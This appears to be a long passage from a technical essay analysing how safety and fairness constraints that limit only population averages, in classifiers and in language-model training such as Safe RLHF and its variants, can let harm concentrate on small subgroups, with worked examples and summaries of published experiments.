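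Without a constraint, the model would give unsafe replies to 73% of ordinary prompts and 98% of high-gain prompts. The average cost reaches zero at λ = 0.52, where these shares fall to 49% and 95%. The constraint removes a third of the unsafe replies to ordinary prompts but hardly any of those to high-gain prompts. If the high-gain prompts came mainly from one group of users, that group would receive unsafe replies almost every time, even though the average cost over all users met the target exactly.

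The result follows from how much reward an unsafe reply gains per unit of cost. Switching from the safe reply to the unsafe one raises the cost by 2 units, so this rate is 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 2 on high-gain prompts. As in the linear case, the majority's rate largely determines the penalty per unit of cost, which is 0.52 here. That is just high enough to discourage unsafe replies on ordinary prompts, but it is only about a quarter of the reward they gain per unit of cost on high-gain prompts.

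The table varies one feature of the example at a time.

| Share of high-gain prompts | β | Average cost allowed | λ | Unsafe replies, ordinary prompts | Unsafe replies, high-gain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 49% | 95% |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 39% | 93% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 18% | 82% |
| 2% | 4 | 0 | 0.53 | 50% | 68% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.51 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 1 | −0.5 | 1.08 | 24% | 86% |

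Making the high-gain group ten times as large lowers its rate of unsafe replies only from 95% to 93%. The change affects everyone else more, because their replies have to be safer to compensate. Which group has the higher exchange rate matters much more than group size. If the 98% had the reward gain of 4 and the 2% had the gain of 1, λ would be 1.98, and the model would give unsafe replies to 51% of the large group's prompts and 5% of the small group's.

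The KL penalty softens the all-or-nothing rule of the linear case. At β = 4, the penalty strongly discourages departures from the starting model, and the unsafe share on high-gain prompts is 68%. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the model gives the unsafe reply to nearly every high-gain prompt. The average cost on ordinary prompts then approaches −0.02, the same disparity that a linear objective would give a 98% majority offsetting a 2% group at +1.

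At first, a stricter limit reduces harm mostly on ordinary prompts. Chittepu and colleagues show that as λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost among replies to the same prompt, divided by β. This variance is large where the model gives a mix of safe and unsafe replies, and small where it nearly always gives the same kind. In the example, raising λ from 0.52 to 0.62 would cut unsafe replies by about 5 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 1 point on high-gain prompts. Lowering the allowed average cost from 0 to −0.5 halves the unsafe replies to ordinary prompts but leaves 86% on high-gain prompts.

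The multiplier λ can rise steeply as the limit on average cost approaches the lowest average the model can achieve. Chittepu and colleagues calculated multipliers for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, using 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled replies each. Their method leaves the model unchanged and picks the reply with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier was 0.07 for a limit of −3.5, 0.61 for −4, 1.66 for −4.25 and 17.4 for −4.5, and no multiplier could bring the average down to −5.

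The multiplier determines how much more reward an unsafe reply must earn to be favored over a safe one. If the unsafe reply costs 2 units more, its reward advantage must exceed 1.2 at a multiplier of 0.61, and 34 at a multiplier of 17.4. A single limit on average cost is therefore most likely to leave concentrated harm when it is loose enough to keep the multiplier below the reward gained per unit of added cost on some prompts.

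If the example required an average cost of zero on each kind of prompt separately, λ would be 0.5 for ordinary prompts and 2 for high-gain prompts, and the unsafe share would be 50% on both. The objective would fall from 0.547 under the single limit to 0.530. Compared with separate limits, the single limit adds 0.026 to the objective on high-gain prompts and subtracts 0.009 on ordinary ones, so its whole advantage comes from the 2% of prompts that are high-gain.

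## The conditions the prediction depends on

In the examples so far, an optimiser met an average-zero constraint by treating small groups very differently from everyone else. Those results relied on features of the constraint, the population and the model that may be missing in practice. An average-zero constraint should concentrate harm in a small subgroup if six premises hold:

1. The constraint covers only an average over the population.
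2. Better-than-required treatment earns credit that offsets harm elsewhere.
3. The subgroup has a higher exchange rate than most people, or it counts for more in the constraint than in the loss.
4. The model can recognise members of the subgroup from its input.
5. The model has the capacity to treat them differently.
6. Training pushes far enough to reach the constrained optimum.

A small group may do badly even when some of these conditions don't hold, for instance because the training data contain few examples from that group. The experiments below come from research on fair classifiers published since 2017. Each is relevant to one or two of the conditions, and none tests the whole prediction.

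### The constraint covers only an average

Limiting each group's disparity breaks this premise. In the linear example with groups of 90%, 8% and 2% and exchange rates of 1, 2 and 5, the two smaller groups ended with the worst possible disparity, +1. If no group's disparity could exceed 0.1, both would end at 0.1 and the 90% group at about −0.01. The objective would fall from 0.16 to 0.016, so the limit would remove nine-tenths of the gain from treating the groups differently.

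Many fairness rules fall in between, because they constrain the averages of a few broad groups but not the subgroups within them. In 2018, Kearns and colleagues tested how well such rules protect subgroups in real data. Their four datasets covered violent crime in 1,994 US communities, the bar exam results of 2,053 law students, the course results of 396 school students and the incomes of 2,021 adults. On each, they trained linear classifiers to have equal false positive rates across groups defined by a single protected attribute, such as race or age. A false positive is, for example, a peaceful community labeled violent. They then searched for the largest violation in any subgroup that a weighted sum of the protected attributes could pick out. As in their definition of subgroup fairness, they measured a violation as the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the subgroup's share of the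 population.

On every dataset except the law students, constraining single attributes left much larger violations than constraining subgroups directly. On the crime data, the classifier trained without constraints had a violation of 0.026, equivalent to a gap of 26 percentage points for a subgroup containing 10% of the communities. Constraining subgroups directly reduced the violation to below 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. On the school students, the same method eliminated the violation with a 2% increase in error. The single-attribute method never reduced the violation below 0.002, and its error rose by more than 3%.

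These figures show that the broad constraints left room for disparities in subgroups, but not that the constraints caused them. On every dataset except the one on school students, tightening the single-attribute constraints also reduced the subgroup violations, though by less than the direct method did. If the optimiser had been meeting the constraints by moving unfairness into subgroups, the subgroup violations would probably have grown. Kearns and colleagues also measured everything on their training data, so the size of the violations on new data is unknown.

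A later paper, *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found less need for subgroup methods. It compared subgroups' shares of positive predictions on data held back from training. On an income dataset with 16 subgroups and a Dutch census dataset with 4, penalising gaps for one attribute at a time gave about the same subgroup fairness as the Kearns method. This simpler approach did worse on a set of online comments with 24 subgroups. It also did worse than a new method by Kim and colleagues on the crime data, where 18 attributes produce 1,180 subgroups and all but five contain at most 1% of the communities.

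The income data came from the same census extract that showed a large difference in the 2018 experiments. The two results may not conflict, because Kearns and colleagues searched a much larger collection of subgroups and compared false positive rates. Both measures multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a subgroup of 0.1% hardly affects either. A recent survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes subgroup violations as pervasive among common fairness methods. That description seems too strong for datasets with only a few large subgroups, given the 2025 results.

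Averaging a fairness constraint over time leaves room for disparities, just as averaging it over people does. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm for predictions that arrive in small batches. It allows individual batches to violate a fairness constraint as long as the batches together satisfy it over time. People in one batch could therefore face a disparity that is offset only by how the algorithm treats people in later batches.

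### Better-than-required treatment earns credit

If the courier's customers refused early deliveries, nothing could offset lateness on route A, so the average could be zero only if both routes ran on time. A positive-part penalty, which counts only costs above zero, has the same effect in training if it must average exactly zero.

Removing the credit for better treatment helps less when the limit allows some harm. Suppose the three groups' average disparity can be at most 0.02. If better treatment earns credit, the optimiser gives both smaller groups a disparity of +1 and the 90% group about −0.09. If only harm counts, it gives the 2% group +1 and the other two zero. This protects the 8% group, but the optimiser uses the whole allowance on the 2% group because that group has the highest exchange rate.

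### Subgroups differ in exchange rate or in weight

When the objective is linear and every group has the same exchange rate, the gain from harming one group exactly equals the loss from treating others better. Every set of disparities that averages zero then gives the same objective value, so optimisation does not favour a harmful one. If extra disparity brings diminishing gains, as on the courier's routes, equal exchange rates lead to equal treatment.

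Diminishing gains are also an objection to the linear result. In many real problems, the loss from a disparity grows more than proportionally with its size, so the optimum should spread harm thinly instead of concentrating it on a few people. Suppose that in the three-group example a disparity of d also adds a loss of 5d² per person. Each group's best disparity is then its exchange rate minus the population average of 1.16, all divided by 10. This gives −0.016 for the 90% group, 0.084 for the 8% group and 0.384 for the 2% group.

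The extreme values are gone, and a steeper cost would shrink all three numbers further. But the 2% group now bears 53% of the total harm, up from 20%, because the linear solution had put both small groups at the same maximum. A curved cost reduces harm overall but evens it out only among groups with similar exchange rates.

Squared error is curved in this way too, yet in the solution by Nabi and colleagues the predictions for a 2% group moved 25 times as far as those for a 50% group with the same initial gap. The optimiser moves both groups' predictions until one more step in either group would add the same amount to the loss, and errors on the smaller group have a twenty-fifth of the weight.

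A sharper curve reduces this multiple. If the added error grows with the qth power of the change, the same reasoning gives a multiple of 25 to the power 1/(q − 1):

| Added error grows with | How far the 2% group moves, relative to the 50% group |
|---|---|
| the power 1.5 | 625 times |
| the square | 25 times |
| the cube | 5 times |
| the fourth power | 2.9 times |

The objection is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but even with a fourth-power loss, the rare group still moves nearly three times as far.

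An engineer could instead make the groups count equally in the loss. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, balanced their training data by dropping people from the larger group or duplicating people from the smaller one. In one dataset of bank customers, the two age groups had 39,210 and 1,978 members. Balancing the data made the classifiers' acceptance rates more equal, although accuracy sometimes fell. Balancing would not fully remove the distortion under squared error, because two groups of equal size overall can still be very unequal in size among people with a particular set of background features.

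### The model can recognise the subgroup

A model can act only on the information in its input, which may be a few columns of data for a loan classifier and is whatever the user writes for a language model. Suppose a 2% subgroup has an exchange rate of 5 and everyone else has a rate of 1. If the input carries no information about who belongs to the subgroup, its members get the same mix of treatment as everyone else, so an average of zero over the population means an average of zero for the subgroup.

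Now suppose the model can detect a trait that 80% of the subgroup and 5% of other people have. People with the trait make up 6.5% of the population, but only a quarter of them belong to the subgroup, so their average exchange rate is about 2. That is still higher than the rate for people without the trait, so under a linear objective the optimum gives everyone with the trait a disparity of +1. The subgroup's average disparity is then 0.79, and three people outside the subgroup who share the trait are harmed for every member who is.

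The model's poor recognition of subgroup members protects them much better when the penalty for disparity is curved. With the extra penalty of 5d², the subgroup's average disparity would be 0.39 if the model could identify every member, but 0.07 if it had only the trait to identify them by.

Lipton and colleagues observed the effect of partial recognition in simulated hiring data, where a classifier used hair length as a stand-in for sex. They repeated the experiment with the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained two classifiers on the altered records, one without a constraint and one with a limit on the correlation between gender and the classifier's scores.

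Neither classifier was given an applicant's gender, and the other attributes predicted it only weakly. A model trained to predict gender from those attributes ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

On the half of the records kept for testing, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of these applicants were women, all with attributes more typical of men. Many of the applicants who gained a place were men with attributes more typical of women. Five cases are not many, and the discrimination was artificial, but the constraint did harm some of the women it was meant to help.

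Using gender explicitly, by setting separate admission thresholds for men and women, worked slightly better than the constraint. The women's admission rate was 78.3% of the men's, compared with 77.6% for the constrained classifier at the same accuracy and 71.4% without a constraint. Of five public datasets, the constraint raised the corresponding ratio on three and lowered it slightly on two. Separate thresholds brought it to about 100% on four of the five with no further loss of accuracy.

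In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) looked for similar effects in neural networks. They applied seven fairness methods to five datasets and compared each model's ranking of people with that of an ordinary network. The four methods that alter the training data or the training process all reordered people within groups. One of them, which trains the classifier against a second network that predicts each person's sex from the classifier's output, reversed the order of about 11% of all pairs of women in the income data. Another method reversed about 88% of all pairs in the law-school data. Setting a separate threshold for each group after training left the order unchanged.

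Goethals and colleagues argue that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the data are biased within that group, and these methods do not assume such bias. Their results are weaker evidence of concentrated harm than the case of the five rejected women, because a change in ranking does not show which traits the model relied on. Some of the reordering may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

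An engineer without data on group membership may estimate it and constrain the model using those estimates. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which the best possible predictor that is fair to the estimated groups is still unfair to the true ones. Hiding group membership from the model or estimating it therefore does not reliably prevent disparities between the true groups.

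### The model can treat the subgroup differently

Some models are too simple to apply a separate rule to a subgroup. For example, a scoring formula that adds points for each attribute and accepts everyone above a threshold cannot accept blue men and green women while rejecting green men and blue women. A blue man and a green woman together score the same as a green man and a blue woman, because each pair includes every attribute once. If both members of one pair are above the threshold, at least one member of the other pair must be above it too.

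Neural networks do not have this limitation, but all groups share the same parameters, so a change that worsens one subgroup's treatment will usually affect other people too. This is a reasonable objection to the calculations above, which let the optimiser choose each group's disparity separately. How much the shared parameters protect a subgroup depends on whom else the change affects. If the change worsens everyone's treatment equally, the model can compensate by improving everyone's treatment equally, which leaves the subgroup's position the same. Shared parameters protect a subgroup only when the model cannot easily separate its members from other people. Larger models can draw finer distinctions, so this protection should weaken as models grow.

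Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tested how a model's complexity affects its response to an averaged constraint. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, a US census dataset, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They wanted men and women to have equal rates of positive predictions. A prediction jumps from negative to positive when the model's score crosses zero, and gradient-based training cannot handle that jump. The usual workaround, which Lipton and colleagues had also used, is to constrain the two groups' average scores.

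Tightening this constraint brought the rates of positive predictions closer together for simple models but had almost no effect for complex ones. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few selected people, which hardly affects its decisions overall.

For example, suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and a classifier gives everyone a score of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). It accepts 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0, so the average scores are 0.2 and −0.2. If one accepted person in group 0 had a score of 41 instead of 1, both averages would be 0.2. The constraint on average scores would then hold exactly, but the acceptance rates would still be 60% and 40%.

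Across six datasets, flexible models were almost always less fair than linear ones under this constraint. The exception was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the flexible model was fairer, although neither model came close to equal rates.

This behaviour resembles the prediction because the optimiser met a constraint on an average by changing a few people's scores a great deal. The harm is different, though, because the applicant whose score rises to 41 already had a place and loses nothing. The rejected members of group 0 are the ones harmed, since the constraint has not removed the original unfairness.

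Later work traced the problem mainly to the use of raw scores. Yao and colleagues found that 7.6% of people in the Adult data, 5.1% in a criminal-justice dataset and 0.8% of the bank customers had scores unusually far from the threshold. Nearly all of these people had positive predictions. The classifiers were logistic models, so even simple models can produce extreme scores.

One solution is to pass each score through a function that levels off, such as an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, before taking the average. This limits how much any one person's score can affect the average. With a standard S-shaped curve, raising the applicant's score from 1 to 41 would add less than 0.003 to the group's average. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) proposed a function of this kind. On synthetic data, it tracked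 the true gap in acceptance rates better than the raw scores did.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, showed that the shape of the curve affects how well a model's actual decisions meet the constraint. They trained a neural network on the Adult data and a linear model on law-school data, and required the lower group's acceptance rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher group's. With a standard S-shaped curve, the models satisfied the constraint as calculated from the curve, but the ratio of acceptance rates in their actual decisions fell well short of the chosen fraction. With a much steeper curve, which gives nearly everyone a value close to 0 or 1, the actual ratio closely matched the chosen fraction.

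Complex models can therefore obey a constraint on acceptance rates if the engineer writes it accurately. This largely answers the 2020 criticism when the aim is to equalise acceptance rates between two named groups. But Khatti and colleagues did not examine subgroups within those groups, where a flexible model can still offset one person's rejection with another's acceptance.

### Training reaches the constrained optimum

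If training stops early, a model may still violate the constraint without having begun to offset one subgroup's disparity with another's. The courier's search for the right penalty passed through a schedule with route A 4 minutes late and route B on time. Stopping there would leave an average lateness of 2 minutes and no early deliveries, and route A would be twice as late as at the constrained optimum.

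Smaller subgroups also take longer to reach their final treatment. In the linear problem, each step of plain gradient ascent changes a group's disparity by the step size times p(a − λ), where p is the group's share of the population and a is its exchange rate. The share affects only the speed, not where the group ends up. With a step size of 0.1 and λ fixed at 1, a 2% group with an exchange rate of 5 takes 125 steps to go from 0 to +1, while a 0.02% group with the same exchange rate takes 12,500. Many optimisers for neural networks adjust the step size for each parameter, which would narrow the difference.

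In some training problems, an engineer can reliably reach the target. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true gap between two groups changes continuously with the multiplier. If one value of the multiplier favours group 1 and another favours group 0, some value in between gives a gap of zero, and repeatedly halving the interval will find it. Ten halvings brought the gap close to zero in all their experiments. On the Adult data, however, the classifier gave nearly everyone the same answer, which equalises the two groups without singling out any subgroup.

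In the Kearns experiments, training settled within a few thousand rounds on the law-school data but was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds on the income data. In a few cases, the single-attribute method gave a better combination of accuracy and subgroup fairness than the method that constrained subgroups directly. Kearns and colleagues point out that this would be impossible with perfect optimisation.

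In a simplified version of the crime problem with two protected attributes, the subgroup that fared worst changed during training. At first, the classifier wrongly labelled majority-white communities as violent more often than others. By round 7 majority-Black communities had the higher error rate, and by round 13 the pattern had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after 1,301 rounds the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. Stopping training in the early rounds could have harmed either set of communities, depending on the round.

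Off-the-shelf methods may also miss their target by a wide margin. Goethals and colleagues ran theirs with default settings. On the income data, the ordinary network's rate of positive predictions was 26 percentage points higher for men than for women. Two of the fairness methods left gaps of 16 and 14 points. Another nearly closed the gap, but did so by giving a positive prediction to only 0.5% of people, when 24% actually had high incomes. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field still has no standard, widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints.

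A model can meet a constraint exactly on its training data without meeting it on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that neural networks can be fairer on their training data than on new data, just as they can be more accurate on it. Small subgroups are most at risk. Kim and colleagues found that large subgroups stayed fair on new data but small ones did not reliably, even when training constrained them directly. A stress test on the Adult data in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) had only about 20 training examples per audited subgroup, about 5 of them with a positive label. With so few examples, a flexible model can satisfy a subgroup's constraint by fitting the quirks of particular people, and its treatment of new members then depends partly on chance.

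## Which safety-training objectives constrain only averages

The classifiers in the previous section had explicit fairness constraints. Language models learn from scores that other models give to their replies, and most safety-training objectives average those scores over the training prompts. The objectives differ in whether they set a limit on harm, and in whether replies that are safer than necessary can offset harm in other replies.

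| Objective | Limit on harm | Credit for extra safety |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward with a KL penalty | None | Whatever the reward model gives |
| Fixed weighted sum of helpfulness and safety | None | Yes, at a constant price |
| Helpfulness multiplied by safety | None | None once a reply fully complies |
| Safe RLHF | On average cost | Yes, at a price that changes during training |
| High-confidence variant of Safe RLHF | On average cost, with high probability | Yes, at a price that changes during training |
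| Fixed-penalty variant of Safe RLHF | On average cost | Only while the average is above the limit |

### Rewards without a limit on harm

The basic RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, has no target for harm. If the people who compare replies care about both safety and usefulness, the reward model combines the two in a single score. A dangerous reply can then outscore a refusal if it is useful enough, and the amount of harm depends on how the reward model weights safety relative to usefulness.

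A developer can also score helpfulness and safety separately and add the scores with fixed weights. OpenAI's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply. For a request that the model should refuse, one sample rule gives the top score of 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives a reply with disallowed content the lowest score, 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the total reward as

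r_total = r_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ records whether statement i is true of the reply and wᵢ is its weight. Since each statement is either true or false, a single reply can earn only a limited amount of safety credit.

A fixed weighted sum of reward and cost is a Lagrangian with a constant multiplier. In the earlier example with 2% high-gain prompts, where unsafe replies earned the most reward, a fixed weight of 0.52 on cost produces the same model as a limit of zero on average cost.

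If high-gain prompts rise to 20% of the total, a limit on the average cost raises the multiplier, which makes replies to ordinary prompts safer. With a fixed weight, the model's replies to both kinds of prompt stay the same, and the average cost rises to 0.16. A fixed weight can therefore concentrate harm on the prompts where unsafe replies earn the most reward, without making replies to other prompts safer to compensate.

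*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 multiplied helpfulness by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, instead of adding them. A reply that fully complies with the safety policy scores 1 for safety, so further caution does not raise the reward. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so the reward is 0 however helpful the reply is.

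A mildly unsafe reply can still get a higher reward than a safe one. A borderline reply with a safety score of 0.6 and a helpfulness score of 1 gets 0.6, which is more than a fully safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets. Such violations would be most common on requests where a safe reply can't be very useful. They could be concentrated in one subject area, even without extra caution elsewhere to offset them.

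Yuan and colleagues tested their method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and reported the results separately for benign, malicious and *dual-use* requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the new reward improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, a difference that an overall average would not have shown.

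### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first state a stricter goal, which is to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every reply to every prompt at or below zero. They then replace it with a limit on the average, because guaranteeing the safety of every possible reply is "not straightforward using RL methods". Training sees only a sample of replies, and a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a limit on every reply would hardly ever hold exactly. The replacement is

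E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

where C(y, x) is the cost of reply y to prompt x, and d is a number that the developer chooses. A larger d requires a lower average cost.

Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful replies, but it controls that probability only loosely. If the lowest possible cost is −20, an average cost of −12.5 still allows nearly 37.5% of replies to be unsafe, as long as their costs are just above zero and all other replies score −20. With d = 0, almost every reply could be unsafe.

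Making an already safe reply safer also lowers the average cost. Crowdworkers label each reply as safe or unsafe and rank pairs of replies to the same prompt by how harmful they are. The labels train the cost model to give unsafe replies positive costs and safe ones negative costs, while the rankings train it to give some safe replies lower costs than others. Lowering a safe reply's cost from −3 to −15 therefore reduces the average as much as lowering an unsafe reply's cost from 15 to 3.

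The labels are necessary because rankings alone cannot determine where zero lies. Adding 5 to the cost of every reply to one prompt would not change any ranking, or the best policy at a given multiplier, because it would penalize all replies to that prompt equally. But it would raise the average cost, and so change the multiplier for every prompt.

Even with labels, the zero point can be unreliable. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) note that k replies to a prompt provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They construct a case with five replies in which the comparisons push the cost of a reply labelled safe above zero. In one of their real examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this harmless reply unsafe.

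The average also depends on which prompts the developers choose. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open-weight model, in three rounds and changed the mix of prompts each time. As the model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts, they searched for and added new ones that still produced unsafe replies. If they had added easy prompts instead, the average would have fallen without any change in the model's replies.

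*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* reports that costs can vary widely around an acceptable average. It tested several models on 2,000 prompts, with five replies to each. One model met the limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but its standard deviation was 16.70. If its costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of its replies would be unsafe. The released Safe RLHF model had an average of −11.64 and a standard deviation of 10.14, so about 13% of its replies would be unsafe under the same assumption. The paper attributes the variation partly to an objective that emphasizes the average more than the variance.

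Researchers still use this objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard form of constrained RLHF and caps the multiplier. If the multiplier reaches the cap, the objective becomes a fixed weighted sum, and the average cost may stay above its limit. Chittepu and colleagues (2026), who also use the objective, warn that their multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the prompts used to calculate it.

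### High-confidence and fixed-penalty variants

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a model meets the limit on its training prompts but not on new ones. Their method has two steps:

1. They train a candidate model under a stricter limit, which requires the average cost plus a multiple K of the standard deviation to be at or below the threshold.
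2. They test the candidate on prompts held back from training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no model.

For a test of m replies with average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound is

c̄ + t × s/√m

where t depends on the required confidence. If costs are independent and their average is approximately normally distributed, the method has at most a probability δ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold.

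The guarantee still applies to an average. Suppose that 98% of replies have a harm score of −1, and the other 2%, which are all the replies to one subgroup, have a score of 10. The average is −0.78. With 4,000 test replies and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is about −0.75, so the model meets a limit of zero even though every reply to the subgroup is unsafe. A larger test would estimate the average more precisely, but it would not make replies to the subgroup any safer.

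The stricter limit used in training gives small groups some protection, because concentrated harm increases the standard deviation. With the published settings and an illustrative batch of 128 replies, K would be about 0.5. If every reply to everyone else had a cost of −1, the average cost for a 2% subgroup could be at most about 10, compared with 49 under a plain limit on the average. All of the subgroup's replies could still be unsafe, but not by as much.

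The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. If the subgroup in the example grew from 2% to 10% of users, the average cost would rise to 0.1 and break the limit, even though the model treated each person as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts that are rare in training may become more common later.

In 30 trials with a small model, the new method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. In single runs with a larger model, it met all five thresholds tested, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, the cost model learned only from rankings, so nothing in its training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. The trials are good evidence that the method controls the average score, but weaker evidence about how many replies are harmful.

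The fixed-penalty variant, by Pandit and colleagues, removes the search for the right multiplier. It maximises

average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where λ is fixed and d is the highest average cost allowed. The penalty disappears once the average is within the limit. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a safe reply can't build up a large negative cost. But if d were 0.1, a model could give completely unsafe replies to 10% of prompts and perfectly safe replies to the rest without paying any penalty.

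Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the average within a chosen distance of the limit, but in practice they use a moderate value without checking that it is large enough. They acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only on average. They argue that a limit on every reply would be brittle because training would focus on the worst violation. A developer could avoid that problem by averaging a positive-part penalty over all replies.

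### Political even-handedness

AI laboratories have published evaluations of unequal treatment and partial descriptions of how they train against it, but none has publicly described training a language model under an explicit average-zero disparity constraint.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that better match a written list of traits, such as discussing politics without revealing whether the speaker is liberal or conservative. This training rewards individual replies and does not require a measured difference between left and right to average zero.

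The evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political viewpoints, and another model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two newer models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

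These scores average over pairs, but a pair that favours the left and a pair that favours the right both lower the score, so they cannot cancel as they would in an average of a signed disparity. The failures could still be concentrated in a few topics. With nine pairs per topic, a model could treat both sides equally on 143 topics, fail every pair on the other seven, and still score 95%. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight and notes that an ideal evaluation might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public.

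Other evidence from AI labs is also about testing. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its own tests, found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes evaluations of political even-handedness and social bias.

Anthropic has published its prompts, grading instructions and some of the traits it trains for, and OpenAI has published the formula for its GPT-5 safety reward. Neither has published everything that goes into the rewards for its commercial models. Anthropic runs its political evaluation before each launch but does not give a minimum score in its two posts. If developers adjusted a model until its average score was high enough, the evaluation would informally constrain that average.

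*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) targets unequal treatment more directly by constraining the reward model to predict people's preferences equally well across named demographic groups. Disparities within a group can still cancel out, as with other constraints on named groups. The constraint also applies to the reward model's accuracy and does not directly limit disparities in the replies of a language model trained with that reward model.

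*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards each reply for political balance. A judge scores replies from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a score of 3 earns the most. Unhelpful replies earn nothing, so the model cannot achieve balance by avoiding the question. A model that scored 1 on half the topics and 5 on the rest would satisfy an average-zero constraint because its mean score is 3, but under this reward it would do poorly on every topic.

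*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels instead of a constraint. It trains a model on replies written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its position. Users would then ask the trained model for "UNBIASED" replies, which the researchers expected to be more even-handed.

### Safety compensation

The most direct test of cancellation in safety training is in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term *safety compensation* for very cautious replies to some prompts offsetting unsafe replies to others. In its example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. Because the average is below the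 limit, the multiplier falls, and training puts less pressure on the model to correct the second reply.

The same thing can happen with real prompts. On one set of training prompts, Alpaca-7B had an average cost below zero before any safety training, yet nearly half of its replies were unsafe. This shows that the limit lets safe replies offset unsafe ones, but not that training causes this, since the model had not yet been trained under a constraint. In the last steps of fine-tuning with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 replies in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the method that Peng and colleagues propose.

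RePO, a method from Peng and colleagues, gives no credit for costs below zero. It rewards all replies for helpfulness and penalizes unsafe ones. The penalty's weight can rise during training but never fall. Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which both limit average cost. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety.

| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe replies, cost model | Safe replies, GPT-4 |
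|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

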